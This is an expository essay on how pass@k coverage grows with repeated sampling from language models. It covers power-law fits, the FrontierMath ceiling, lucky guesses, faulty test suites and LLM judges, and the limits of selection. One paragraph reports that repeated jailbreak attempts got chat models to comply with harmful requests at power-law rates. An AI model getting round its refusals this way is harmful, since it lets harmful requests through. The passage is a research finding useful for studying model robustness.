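The fit is looser than for the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to training compute, and it is poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Even where the fit is good, extrapolating from the formula assumes that the model can solve every problem, because the formula eventually reaches 100% whatever the constants.

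### From one problem to a benchmark

For a single problem, coverage after $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one sample solves it. Each new sample multiplies the chance of having no solution by $1-p$, so that chance falls exponentially. When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$, so coverage depends on how $k$ compares with $1/p$. A problem with $p = 0.001$ has about a 10% chance of being solved within 100 samples, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for $k$, the problem's coverage rises from near 0 to near 1 over a fairly short stretch.

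If every problem in a benchmark had the same p, coverage of the whole benchmark would make the same quick transition, but on real benchmarks it rises more slowly. The DeepSeek model's average p on SWE-bench Lite was 15.9%. If that had been its success rate on every issue, it would have solved 58% of them within 5 attempts and 97% within 20, but it solved 29.6% within 5 and only 56% within 250. The gap is even larger for Gemma-2B on CodeContests. If its average p of 0.02% had applied to every problem, coverage with 10,000 samples would have been about 86%, but measured coverage was 7.1%. Its few successes must have been concentrated on a small share of the problems.

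An invented benchmark shows how a steady climb can come from such a mixture. It has five equal groups of problems, with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0:

| Group | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
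| p = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| p = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole benchmark | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 73% | 80% |

Between 10 and 10,000 samples, each tenfold increase adds 18 to 20 percentage points. Coverage within a single group doesn't rise this steadily, but overall coverage does because each group is ten times harder than the one before, so when one group is almost fully solved, the next is already partly solved. Coverage at k samples is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k. A coverage curve therefore mostly shows how difficult the benchmark's problems are for that model.

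If p for the impossible group were 0.00001 instead of 0, coverage would be only 0.2 points higher at 1,000 samples. It would be 75% instead of 73% at 10,000 samples, and 93% instead of 80% at 100,000. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 samples therefore could not tell whether the last fifth of the problems was very hard for the model or impossible.

Brown and colleagues also found that, for models from one family on the same task, the S-shaped curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in horizontal position. The same arithmetic suggests an explanation. Multiplying every p by ten, as long as they all stay small, shifts a curve left by a factor of ten without changing its shape. So within a family, a stronger model's success rate may be higher on every problem by roughly the same factor. If so, a weaker model can match it by drawing more samples, up to the point where the weaker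 model's curve flattens.

### The power law

Brown and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of coverage. In a power law, multiplying k by a given number always multiplies the result by the same factor. In exponential decay, adding a given amount to k multiplies the result by the same factor, so the decay is eventually much faster. On a single problem, the negative logarithm of coverage is close to $(1-p)^k$ once k is large, so it falls exponentially. This raises the question of how averaging over problems turns exponential decay into a power law.

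Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the answer lies in the hardest problems. Think of p as varying continuously across a large benchmark, with a density that describes how common each value is. Suppose that near zero this density is approximately $Cp^{b-1}$ for positive constants C and b. (This b is positive, so it is minus the b in the fitted formula above.) The average chance of failing k times is then

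$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,Cp^{b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-pk}\,Cp^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Only values of p near zero matter when k is large, since the model has almost certainly solved everything else by then. When the average failure rate is small, it is almost equal to the negative logarithm of coverage, and the power law follows. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild technical conditions: if the power law holds for large k, the density near zero must have this form. So the power law appears if and only if the density of p near zero is itself a power law.

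The share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x<sup>b</sup>, so a smaller exponent b means that more of the benchmark's problems are very hard. If b is 1, the density of p is flat near zero, and taking ten times as many samples reduces the failures to a tenth of their previous number. If b is 0.2, many more problems have a tiny p, and ten times as many samples still leaves 63% of the failures.

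To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Pythia models' samples on 128 MATH problems. The negative logarithm of coverage fell exponentially on each problem, while the negative logarithm of average coverage across the problems followed a power law. Independent samples practically guarantee the exponential fall, so it was a weak test. The estimated success rates also clustered near zero in the way the theorem requires, which was more informative.

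The same pattern appeared in repeated attempts to "jailbreak" chat models, or get them to comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Across 159 requests, versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all showed the power law, but Llama 3 8B Instruct did not. It eventually complied with every request within the sampling budget. Because none of the requests were very resistant, its average success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

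The jailbreaking results are a reason to be cautious about the hidden-competence argument. Refusals and failed proofs can produce the same kind of curve, so neither the curve's shape nor a simple count of successes is enough to determine why success rates are low.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reached a similar curve from a model with no reasoning in it at all. Levi imagines a system that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. The failure rate differs between items and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Averaging over the items gives, for large k,

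$$\text{pass@}k \approx A\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,k^{-\beta}\right)$$

where α and β set the balance between easy and hard items and B(α, β) is a constant. The exponent β plays the same part as Schaeffer and colleagues' b. When Levi fitted the model to Brown and colleagues' curves, β was typically about 0.35, which means that ten times as many samples leave about 45% of the failures.

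Levi also showed that a different assumption fits about as well when k is large. Under it, every problem is equally hard, but successive attempts overlap more and more, so 10,000 samples are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. That can't be literally true of samples drawn independently from a fixed model. But since both assumptions fit the average curve, a good fit doesn't establish that varying difficulty is the cause. The evidence for that comes from the counts for individual problems.

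The factor A in Levi's formula is a ceiling on coverage, which allows for problems that the system never solves. Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem excludes such problems, because it assumes a smooth density of success rates with no group of problems at exactly zero. If there is such a group, the average failure rate levels off at the group's share of the problems and the power law eventually breaks down, but this can take a large number of samples. In the five-group benchmark, a fifth of the problems are impossible, yet the negative logarithm of coverage falls by between 43% and 50% with each tenfold increase up to 10,000 samples. A true power law would require a constant percentage, but few people would notice the difference on real data. The departure becomes clear only between 10,000 and 100,000 samples, where the fall is 30%.

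This also limits forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues propose predicting the exponent by fitting a distribution to the counts of correct samples, instead of fitting a line to the coverage curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold, or gave the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. Their method assigns problems with no correct samples a success rate between zero and 1/N, and chooses a distribution with the right share of problems in that range. Because the distributions they use are continuous, the method assumes that all of those problems are very hard but solvable. It can therefore predict how quickly a power law will rise but can't show whether coverage has a ceiling.

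### A curve that flattened

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went looking for such a ceiling on FrontierMath, its benchmark of original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing contributes almost nothing. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), published that October, Greg Burnham reported 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark:

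| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Coverage | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that trend continued, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing, so Burnham guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. The results also don't fit Brown and colleagues' formula, which predicts that each doubling reduces the negative logarithm of coverage by the same percentage. The first doubling reduced it by about 14% and the last by about 4%. This pattern suggests that the problems fall into two groups, a large one that GPT-5 solved fairly often and another that it solved extremely rarely or never.

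To check whether more tries would find new solutions, Burnham picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them. Because the test covered only ten problems, this is weaker evidence than a thousand failures might suggest. If GPT-5 would almost certainly have solved a quarter of the 125 problems in 100 more tries, a random ten would still have missed all of those about 6% of the time. The test therefore doesn't firmly rule out that perhaps 30 of the problems were within reach. Epoch AI acknowledges that such an experiment can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one, and that the curve might keep rising very slowly without limit.

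Other models and tools added more than further runs of GPT-5 did. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of models from various developers, which together solved 165 problems, or 57%. GPT-5 solved 134 problems, and the other runs solved all but one of these. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 problems that nothing else had. Its coverage rose from 27% with one run to 49% with 16. Allowing generously for further runs, Burnham estimated that all the models together could solve at most 70% of the problems. He assumed that errors made up to 10% of the problems unsolvable, which left about 20% that were sound but that the models of the day could not solve.

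Later models could score higher by solving the same 57% of problems more reliably, or by solving problems on which every earlier run had failed. Epoch AI would count the second as a meaningful advance in capability.

### What happened to the ceiling

For a while, most of the gains were in reliability. The clearest record comes from Tier 4, a separate set of 48 private research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight between them. At that point, models had solved nine of the 48 at least once. That number had reached 13 before GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, 11 of those 15 had been solved before and 4 were new.

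GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* counts only one of these as new, so some model had already solved the other 17 at least once. For the new one, the model appeared to have found a shortcut in a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Ten more runs with the standard GPT-5.4 model solved another new problem, which brought the number ever solved to 20, or 42%. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, below the 57% that the 2025 models had solved between them. These results fit the idea that later models will reliably solve what today's models solve only occasionally.

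Burnham had made a supposedly cautious allowance of 10% for errors in the benchmark. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in Tiers 1–3, out of an original 300 including the public examples.

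Scores rose sharply after the corrections. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro offers a better comparison because it was scored on both versions. It had scored 50% on the old Tiers 1–3, or about 145 of 290 problems, and The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists it at 82.46% on the new version, or 235 of 285. Some of the difference may come from chance or from changes in how Epoch AI ran the test, but a gain of 90 problems by the same model must be due largely to the corrections.

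The 2025 ceiling was partly due to errors in the benchmark. However many samples a model draws, it won't match a wrong answer key unless it happens to make the same mistake. Faulty problems are also likely to be over-represented among unsolved problems, which is where Burnham's ten came from. The audit left 172 of the original 300 problems unchanged, or 57%, and the 2025 models had solved 57% between them. The match may be partly coincidence, since not every error makes a problem unsolvable, but it suggests that those models had less left to solve than their curves implied. Brown and colleagues had found the same kind of error on a small scale. With 10,000 tries per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the key on all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and the key for that problem was wrong.

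The corrections also make Burnham's question hard to answer. Claude Fable 5's 87% is about 248 problems. Models had solved only 165 by October 2025, so at least 80 or so of the 248 were first solved after that. But 123 problems were corrected, more than enough to account for all of these new solutions. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a dated list of its work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no follow-up that separates the two kinds of gain on Tiers 1–3.

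The published numbers allow a partial answer for Tier 4. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which is 40 of its 41 private problems. Models up to GPT-5.4 had together solved at most 20 of those 40 in recorded runs, so at least 20 were new. Epoch AI had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if all 12 were among the new ones, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 8 problems that had needed no correction and that every model up to GPT-5.4 had failed in every recorded run.

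Better reliability on problems already solved can't explain those eight. GPT-5.4 might have solved some of them with 1,000 or 100,000 samples, since ten runs are too few to reliably detect a success rate below a few per cent. Or its success rate may have been effectively zero, and later training added the missing ability. We can't tell which from the coverage curves, because nobody drew enough samples from the older models while they were current.

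Epoch AI has since turned to problems with no answer key. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026.

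## Lucky guesses and faulty verifiers

A sample counts towards coverage when a verifier marks it correct. The model may have solved the problem, but it may also have guessed the answer, or the verifier may have accepted a wrong one. Every extra sample is another chance for such a fluke, and flukes make up a larger share of the successes on hard problems, where real solutions are scarce. The argument for hidden competence relies on problems that a model first passes after hundreds or thousands of samples, where flukes are hardest to rule out.

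### What guessing alone achieves

The AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, is a standard maths benchmark for language models. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. A program that guessed one of these numbers at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each try. Its chance of being right at least once in k tries is $1-0.999^k$, which is 3% for 32 tries, 6% for 64, 23% for 256 and 64% for 1,024. With 10,000 tries, it would almost certainly guess the right answer to any given problem.

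With 1,024 tries per problem, the guesser would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in each year's contest. Yue and colleagues, who drew up to 1,024 samples per problem, list 23 of the 30 problems from 2024 as solvable by the base model Qwen2.5-7B. A random guesser would do at least that well about one time in ten, so the total is only weak evidence that the model wasn't guessing.

The number of correct samples for each problem is much better evidence. The guesser would average one correct answer in 1,024 tries, and would get five or more on only 0.4% of problems. Guessing at that rate could easily explain a model getting one of its 1,024 samples right, but not 50.

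Real models don't guess uniformly, though. They may favour small numbers, or numbers that appear in the question, so their chance of guessing correctly can be much better than 1 in 1,000 on some problems and worse on others. Yue and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking Qwen2.5-7B for answers without any reasoning. They treated a problem as guessable if the model was right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time, and removing these problems left 18 of the 30.

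Other researchers avoid the difficulty by drawing fewer samples or choosing different tasks. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by luck when k is very large. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) uses up to 1,024 samples, but on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose solutions are hard to guess.

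### Pythia on two benchmarks

Brown and colleagues found that repeated sampling raised Pythia-160M's score on MATH from 0.27% to 57%, while the Pythia models all scored zero on CodeContests. Guessing could account for much of this contrast.

A program that answered every MATH problem with a random whole number from 1 to 200 would be right 0.5% of the time when the answer was in that range and never otherwise. If 57% of the problems had such answers, the program would average 0.29% with one sample and reach 57% with 10,000. Pythia-160M's scores were almost exactly the same. The range was chosen afterwards to fit those scores, so the match doesn't show how Pythia found its answers. But it shows that a model with no mathematical ability could produce both figures, provided that enough of the 128 answers are small whole numbers. Many MATH answers are, though others are fractions or formulas.

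Brown and colleagues published their samples, so anyone could measure the coverage due to guessing by marking each problem's samples against the answer to a different problem with the same type of answer. If guessing alone gave 50% coverage, competence would be needed to explain only a little of the 57%. If it gave 10%, competence would be needed to explain most of it.

Guessing almost never works on CodeContests, where a program has to print the right output for every hidden test. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that guesses at random on each test would pass 12 tests about once in 4,000 tries, and 200 tests about once in 10<sup>60</sup>. Always printing "YES" doesn't work either, because Li and colleagues removed validation and test problems whose tests all had the same correct output.

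Brown and colleagues' explanation for the zeros is that the Pythia models were trained on too little code. This is plausible, since Gemma-2B solved some of the problems and is much smaller than the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters). But it leaves open how much of the 57% on MATH came from guessing.

### Reading the reasoning

Brown and colleagues did check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning, though for a stronger model and easier problems. They read 105 chains of thought, the written working that leads up to an answer, from samples in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had matched the answer key on GSM8K. They grouped the problems by how often the model got them right:

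| Single-sample success rate | Problems | Chains read | Sound | Unsound | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 chains, 96 were sound, which is good evidence that the model was mostly not guessing on GSM8K. But there is little evidence about the hardest problems. Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, the top row has 12 chains from four problems. Even if those chains were independent, 11 sound ones out of 12 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The row also includes problems with success rates of up to 10%, far above the 1 in 1,000 at which guessing becomes a serious worry.

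The wrong answer key produced a false success. The smaller, weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct got credit for the problem because it matched the key's wrong answer at least three times, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct never did.

Yue and colleagues examined rare successes. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that their base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one valid chain of thought. On the filtered AIME problems, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. One valid chain shows that a model can produce a correct solution, so these results are evidence against pure luck, though the AIME sample is very small.

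It is not always easy to decide whether a solution is valid. One AIME problem describes a town of 900 residents and asks how many own all four items on a list. The solution requires subtracting 905 from 2,024. In a sample that Yue and colleagues present as correct, the model wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The model had a workable method, but it also needed luck to reach the right answer, 73, because the errors cancelled only when both numbers were too small by 100. It had used the correct 905 earlier in the same solution, and if it had used 905 again with 1,924, its final answer would have been wrong.

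### Using a model as the grader

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning in each solution, because people can't read thousands of long solutions. The judge checked every solution several times. The paper's measure, CoT-Pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample only if its final answer is right and the judge approves its reasoning. Wen and colleagues also read many solutions and report that the base model Qwen2.5-32B often reached correct AIME answers through flawed reasoning. On easier benchmarks such as MATH-500, it produced properly reasoned solutions within a few samples.

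The measure is only as good as the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the original one, by damaging solutions on purpose. They took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made several altered copies of each. The table gives the share that each judge accepted:

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
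|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted more of them when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer, even though more of the solution was then wrong. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning matched the answer. The original judge accepted most of the wrong answers either way.

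The test may be a little harsh, because Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether each altered number affected later steps, and a human grader might also forgive an isolated slip, as with the town of 900 residents. But if a judge accepts 71% of solutions with a wrong final answer, its approval is poor evidence that the reasoning in the other solutions is sound.

The judges' results did differ between older and newer models. For the Qwen2.5 models, pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by 2.7 points with one sample and 19.7 points with 64. For a newer group of models, the gap was 2.0 points with one sample and only 4.1 with 64. We would expect the gap to widen with more samples if the additional problems were often solved by luck, so the widening is a reason for caution about large-k results from the Qwen2.5 family, which includes the base models that Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used.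 The small gap for the newer models is harder to interpret, because their reasoning may be better or their errors may be harder for the judges to detect.

### Requiring more than one success

Another approach is to leave the reasoning aside and require a minimum success rate. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) introduced G-Pass@k, which requires a set share of the k samples to be correct instead of just one. Dragoi and colleagues' Cover@τ is similar, counting the problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. They also showed how it relates to pass@k:

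$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here G(τ) is the model's Cover@τ score. Pass@k is a weighted average of the Cover@τ scores at all thresholds, and thresholds near zero get more of the weight as k grows. The total weight on thresholds below some value x is $1-(1-x)^k$, the same expression as the chance of a lucky guess. With k = 1,024, 64% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.001, which a random guesser would meet on the AIME.

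Dragoi and colleagues report results at thresholds of τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. On a set of integration problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 55.7% at the lower threshold and 39.7% at the higher one, so it reliably solved most of the problems that met the lower threshold. On five other mathematical tasks, its average fell from 14.9% to 1.1%. But even τ = 0.2 excludes every rare success, whether lucky or real. A test for latent competence should instead set the threshold a few times above the chance rate, at perhaps 0.5% for the AIME. A problem with 30 possible answers has a chance rate of 3.3% and needs a much higher threshold.

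### Wrong programs that pass

A partly correct program can pass a full set of unit tests if the tests miss its faults. A wrong sample that the verifier accepts is called a false positive. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass such tests by guesswork, which is right for random output but does not rule out false positives from partly correct programs.

Li and colleagues found that false positives were common when they prepared CodeContests. They manually checked one passing program for each of 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved with a million samples per problem. Although these programs passed all the tests collected so far, about 12 per problem, 62% of them were wrong. Li and colleagues then created more tests by making small changes to existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output. They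 also dropped problems that still had too few tests. In a second check of 50 problems, with about 200 tests each, 4% of the passing programs were wrong. Another 42% gave correct outputs but were too slow for a real contest.

A curve based on the original tests would have appeared to show rapidly growing ability, even though many of the programs counted as correct were wrong. The improved figure of 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be above 10%. Official contest tests also miss bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that five AI coding agents together found bugs in at least 906 of 20,375 programs that such tests had accepted, or 4.4%, and confirmed each bug with an input on which the program fails.

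Some tests are also flaky, meaning they can give different results on the same program. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that at least one wrong repair will pass such tests. If each wrong repair has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 will pass. But flaky tests don't explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%, because Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the affected problems.

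Verifiers also reject correct samples, which makes coverage too low. Of the 122 CodeContests test problems with known Python solutions, Brown and colleagues found 35 for which the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. For others, the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, so the method that had reduced false positives also introduced false negatives. On such problems, a correct program passes only if its outputs happen to match those in the tests.

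A limit on output length can have the same effect, since a model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for two small Qwen models on the 2026 AIME, coverage with 64 samples rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Many of the earlier failures were therefore due to the limit rather than a lack of ability.

### A ceiling on precision

False positives matter even more to someone who has to choose a sample and use it. Suppose a model's single-sample success rate on a problem is 0.001, and the verifier accepts every correct sample and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 samples, the verifier accepts all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted samples, or about 9%, are correct. Drawing more samples increases the number of correct and wrong samples accepted in the same proportion, so the share that is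 correct stays at about 9%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the general case. If f is the share of wrong samples that the verifier accepts and t the share of correct ones, a random sample passes with probability $s=tp+f(1-p)$. Someone who draws N samples and picks at random among those that pass will end up with a correct one with probability

$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

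The part in brackets is the chance that anything passes at all. The fraction in front is the ceiling that N can't change. In the example, coverage and the chance of picking a correct sample soon separate:

| Samples | Coverage | Chance that the chosen sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9.1% |

With few samples, the verifier seems almost perfect because it has had few chances to make a mistake. The ceiling also depends on the problem. With p = 0.1, the same verifier would be right 92% of the time. To reach 90% with p = 0.001, it could accept only about one wrong sample in 9,000. A sound proof checker accepts no wrong samples, so it has no such ceiling, provided that the formal statement matches what its author intended.

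Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each has its original tests and a much larger set of tests that other researchers added later. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the larger set. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

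Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. For some models, even the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked sample from GPT-4o. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o, however many samples it draws.

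Stroebl and colleagues also worked out when to stop sampling if a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses points. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with no penalty for computation. This is because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few tries, and on the harder tasks that remain, the first program to pass the tests is more likely to be wrong. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. These results don't establish five as a general limit, because they depend heavily on tasks with poor tests, and for some models the risk of accepting a wrong program grew much more slowly.

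Iyengar's analysis of the same data found that the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect. The original HumanEval tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs from GPT-4o, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, which is about the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

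Weak tests can also affect what a model learns because, strictly speaking, a verifier draws out only the ability to pass that verifier. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that when the reinforcement learning data included problems with weak tests, accuracy on properly tested problems suddenly fell partway through training. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to ignore unusual cases or to write programs that were too slow.

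### Why voting and scoring level off

Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose an answer to maths word problems without the answer key: majority voting, which takes the most common final answer; taking the sample with the highest score from a reward model, a model trained to rate outputs; and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage kept climbing to 98%, but between 100 and 10,000 samples the largest improvement in accuracy from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

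Voting levels off because extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer. If the model gives a certain wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, 100 samples are usually enough to show that the wrong answer is more common, and voting over 10,000 will still choose it. An answer with p = 0.001 can win only if every wrong answer is even rarer. In Iyengar's analysis of these samples, the model was right 27% of the time with one sample and about 43% with voting. The remaining gap to 98% consists of problems on which the model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

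A reward model could in principle find a rare correct answer, since it scores each sample separately. But it picks only the top-scoring sample, and Iyengar proves that as N grows, precision approaches the share of the very highest-scoring samples that are correct. With p = 0.001, there are 999 wrong samples for each correct one, so the chosen sample will usually be wrong unless the reward model almost never gives a wrong sample a top score. This also explains how more samples can make the result worse, as they did beyond about 400 for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

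Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges agreed less on wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 samples per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 points.

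## How much selection can add to a model

Even a perfect verifier can only choose among samples the model has generated. This limits how much of a success can be due to the verifier, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### The N-fold bound

Suppose that one sample has some property with probability p. The property could be passing every hidden test, but it could equally be containing an insult or rhyming. The sample that best-of-N returns can have the property only if at least one of the N independent samples has it, so

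$$P(\text{output has the property}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

The middle expression is the formula for coverage. The last expression adds p once for each of the N samples. This counts a pool with two correct samples twice, so the sum can overestimate coverage but never underestimate it.

The bound holds for every method of choosing, including a perfect proof checker or a human expert. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same fact about single outputs, that best-of-N makes no output more than N times as probable as it was under the model. If p is 0.001, selecting from 100 samples can raise the chance of success to at most 9.5%. If p is one in a billion, selecting from a million samples can raise it to at most one in a thousand, and if p is zero, selection cannot raise it at all.

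The limit Np holds even if the samples are correlated. The tighter limit needs independence, and *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that correlated samples give lower coverage than the formula for independent ones. Both limits assume a fixed prompt. NVIDIA's olympiad system put the scores from each round into the next prompt, so p could differ between rounds, and the limits apply only within a round. If the verifier has flaws, selection can also make outputs that fool it up to N times more common.

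### Counting in bits

Each doubling of probability is one bit, so an increase by a factor of N is log<sub>2</sub> N bits. The verifier only picks which of the N samples to keep, and specifying that choice takes at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Selection therefore adds at most 10 bits with 1,000 samples and 20 bits with a million.

Selecting from a million samples can provide about 20 bits, but random typing would need far more to produce a particular program. AlphaCode had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, so specifying each token takes about 13 bits. The median human solution in its contest data was 606 characters long, or perhaps 200 tokens. There are about 2<sup>2,600</sup> strings of 200 tokens, so singling out one of them takes about 2,600 bits, or 130 times what a million samples can provide.

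Many programs solve the same problem, since a programmer can rename variables or reorder steps. Suppose, generously, that only 40 of the 200 tokens had to be right and the others could be anything. Finding a correct program would still take 519 bits. Selection from a million samples could supply about 20 of those bits, or 4%, and the model would have to supply the rest.

In general, let q be the success rate of some baseline, such as random typing, and p the model's single-sample success rate. Then

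$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}=\log_2\frac{p}{q}+\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

The left side is the total distance from the baseline to certain success. The first term on the right is the part of that distance the model covers, and the second is the part selection has to add.

This answers the infinite-monkeys objection in its original form. The monkey eventually types any given text only because it has unlimited time. With a million attempts at the generous version of the programming task, its chance of success would be about 1 in 10<sup>150</sup>. If a language model succeeds within a million samples, selection from noise can't explain its success.

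### A monkey that writes fluent code

In this calculation, everything that separates the model from random typing counts in its favor, including spelling keywords correctly and closing brackets. A critic could therefore propose comparing the model with a generator that writes plausible programs without reading the problem. That generator would beat random typing by hundreds of bits despite having no competence at the task.

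Li and colleagues write that the first stage of AlphaCode's training, on GitHub code, greatly reduces the space of programs to search. They report that models trained only on this code can write good code and solve simple programming problems, but can solve very few contest problems.

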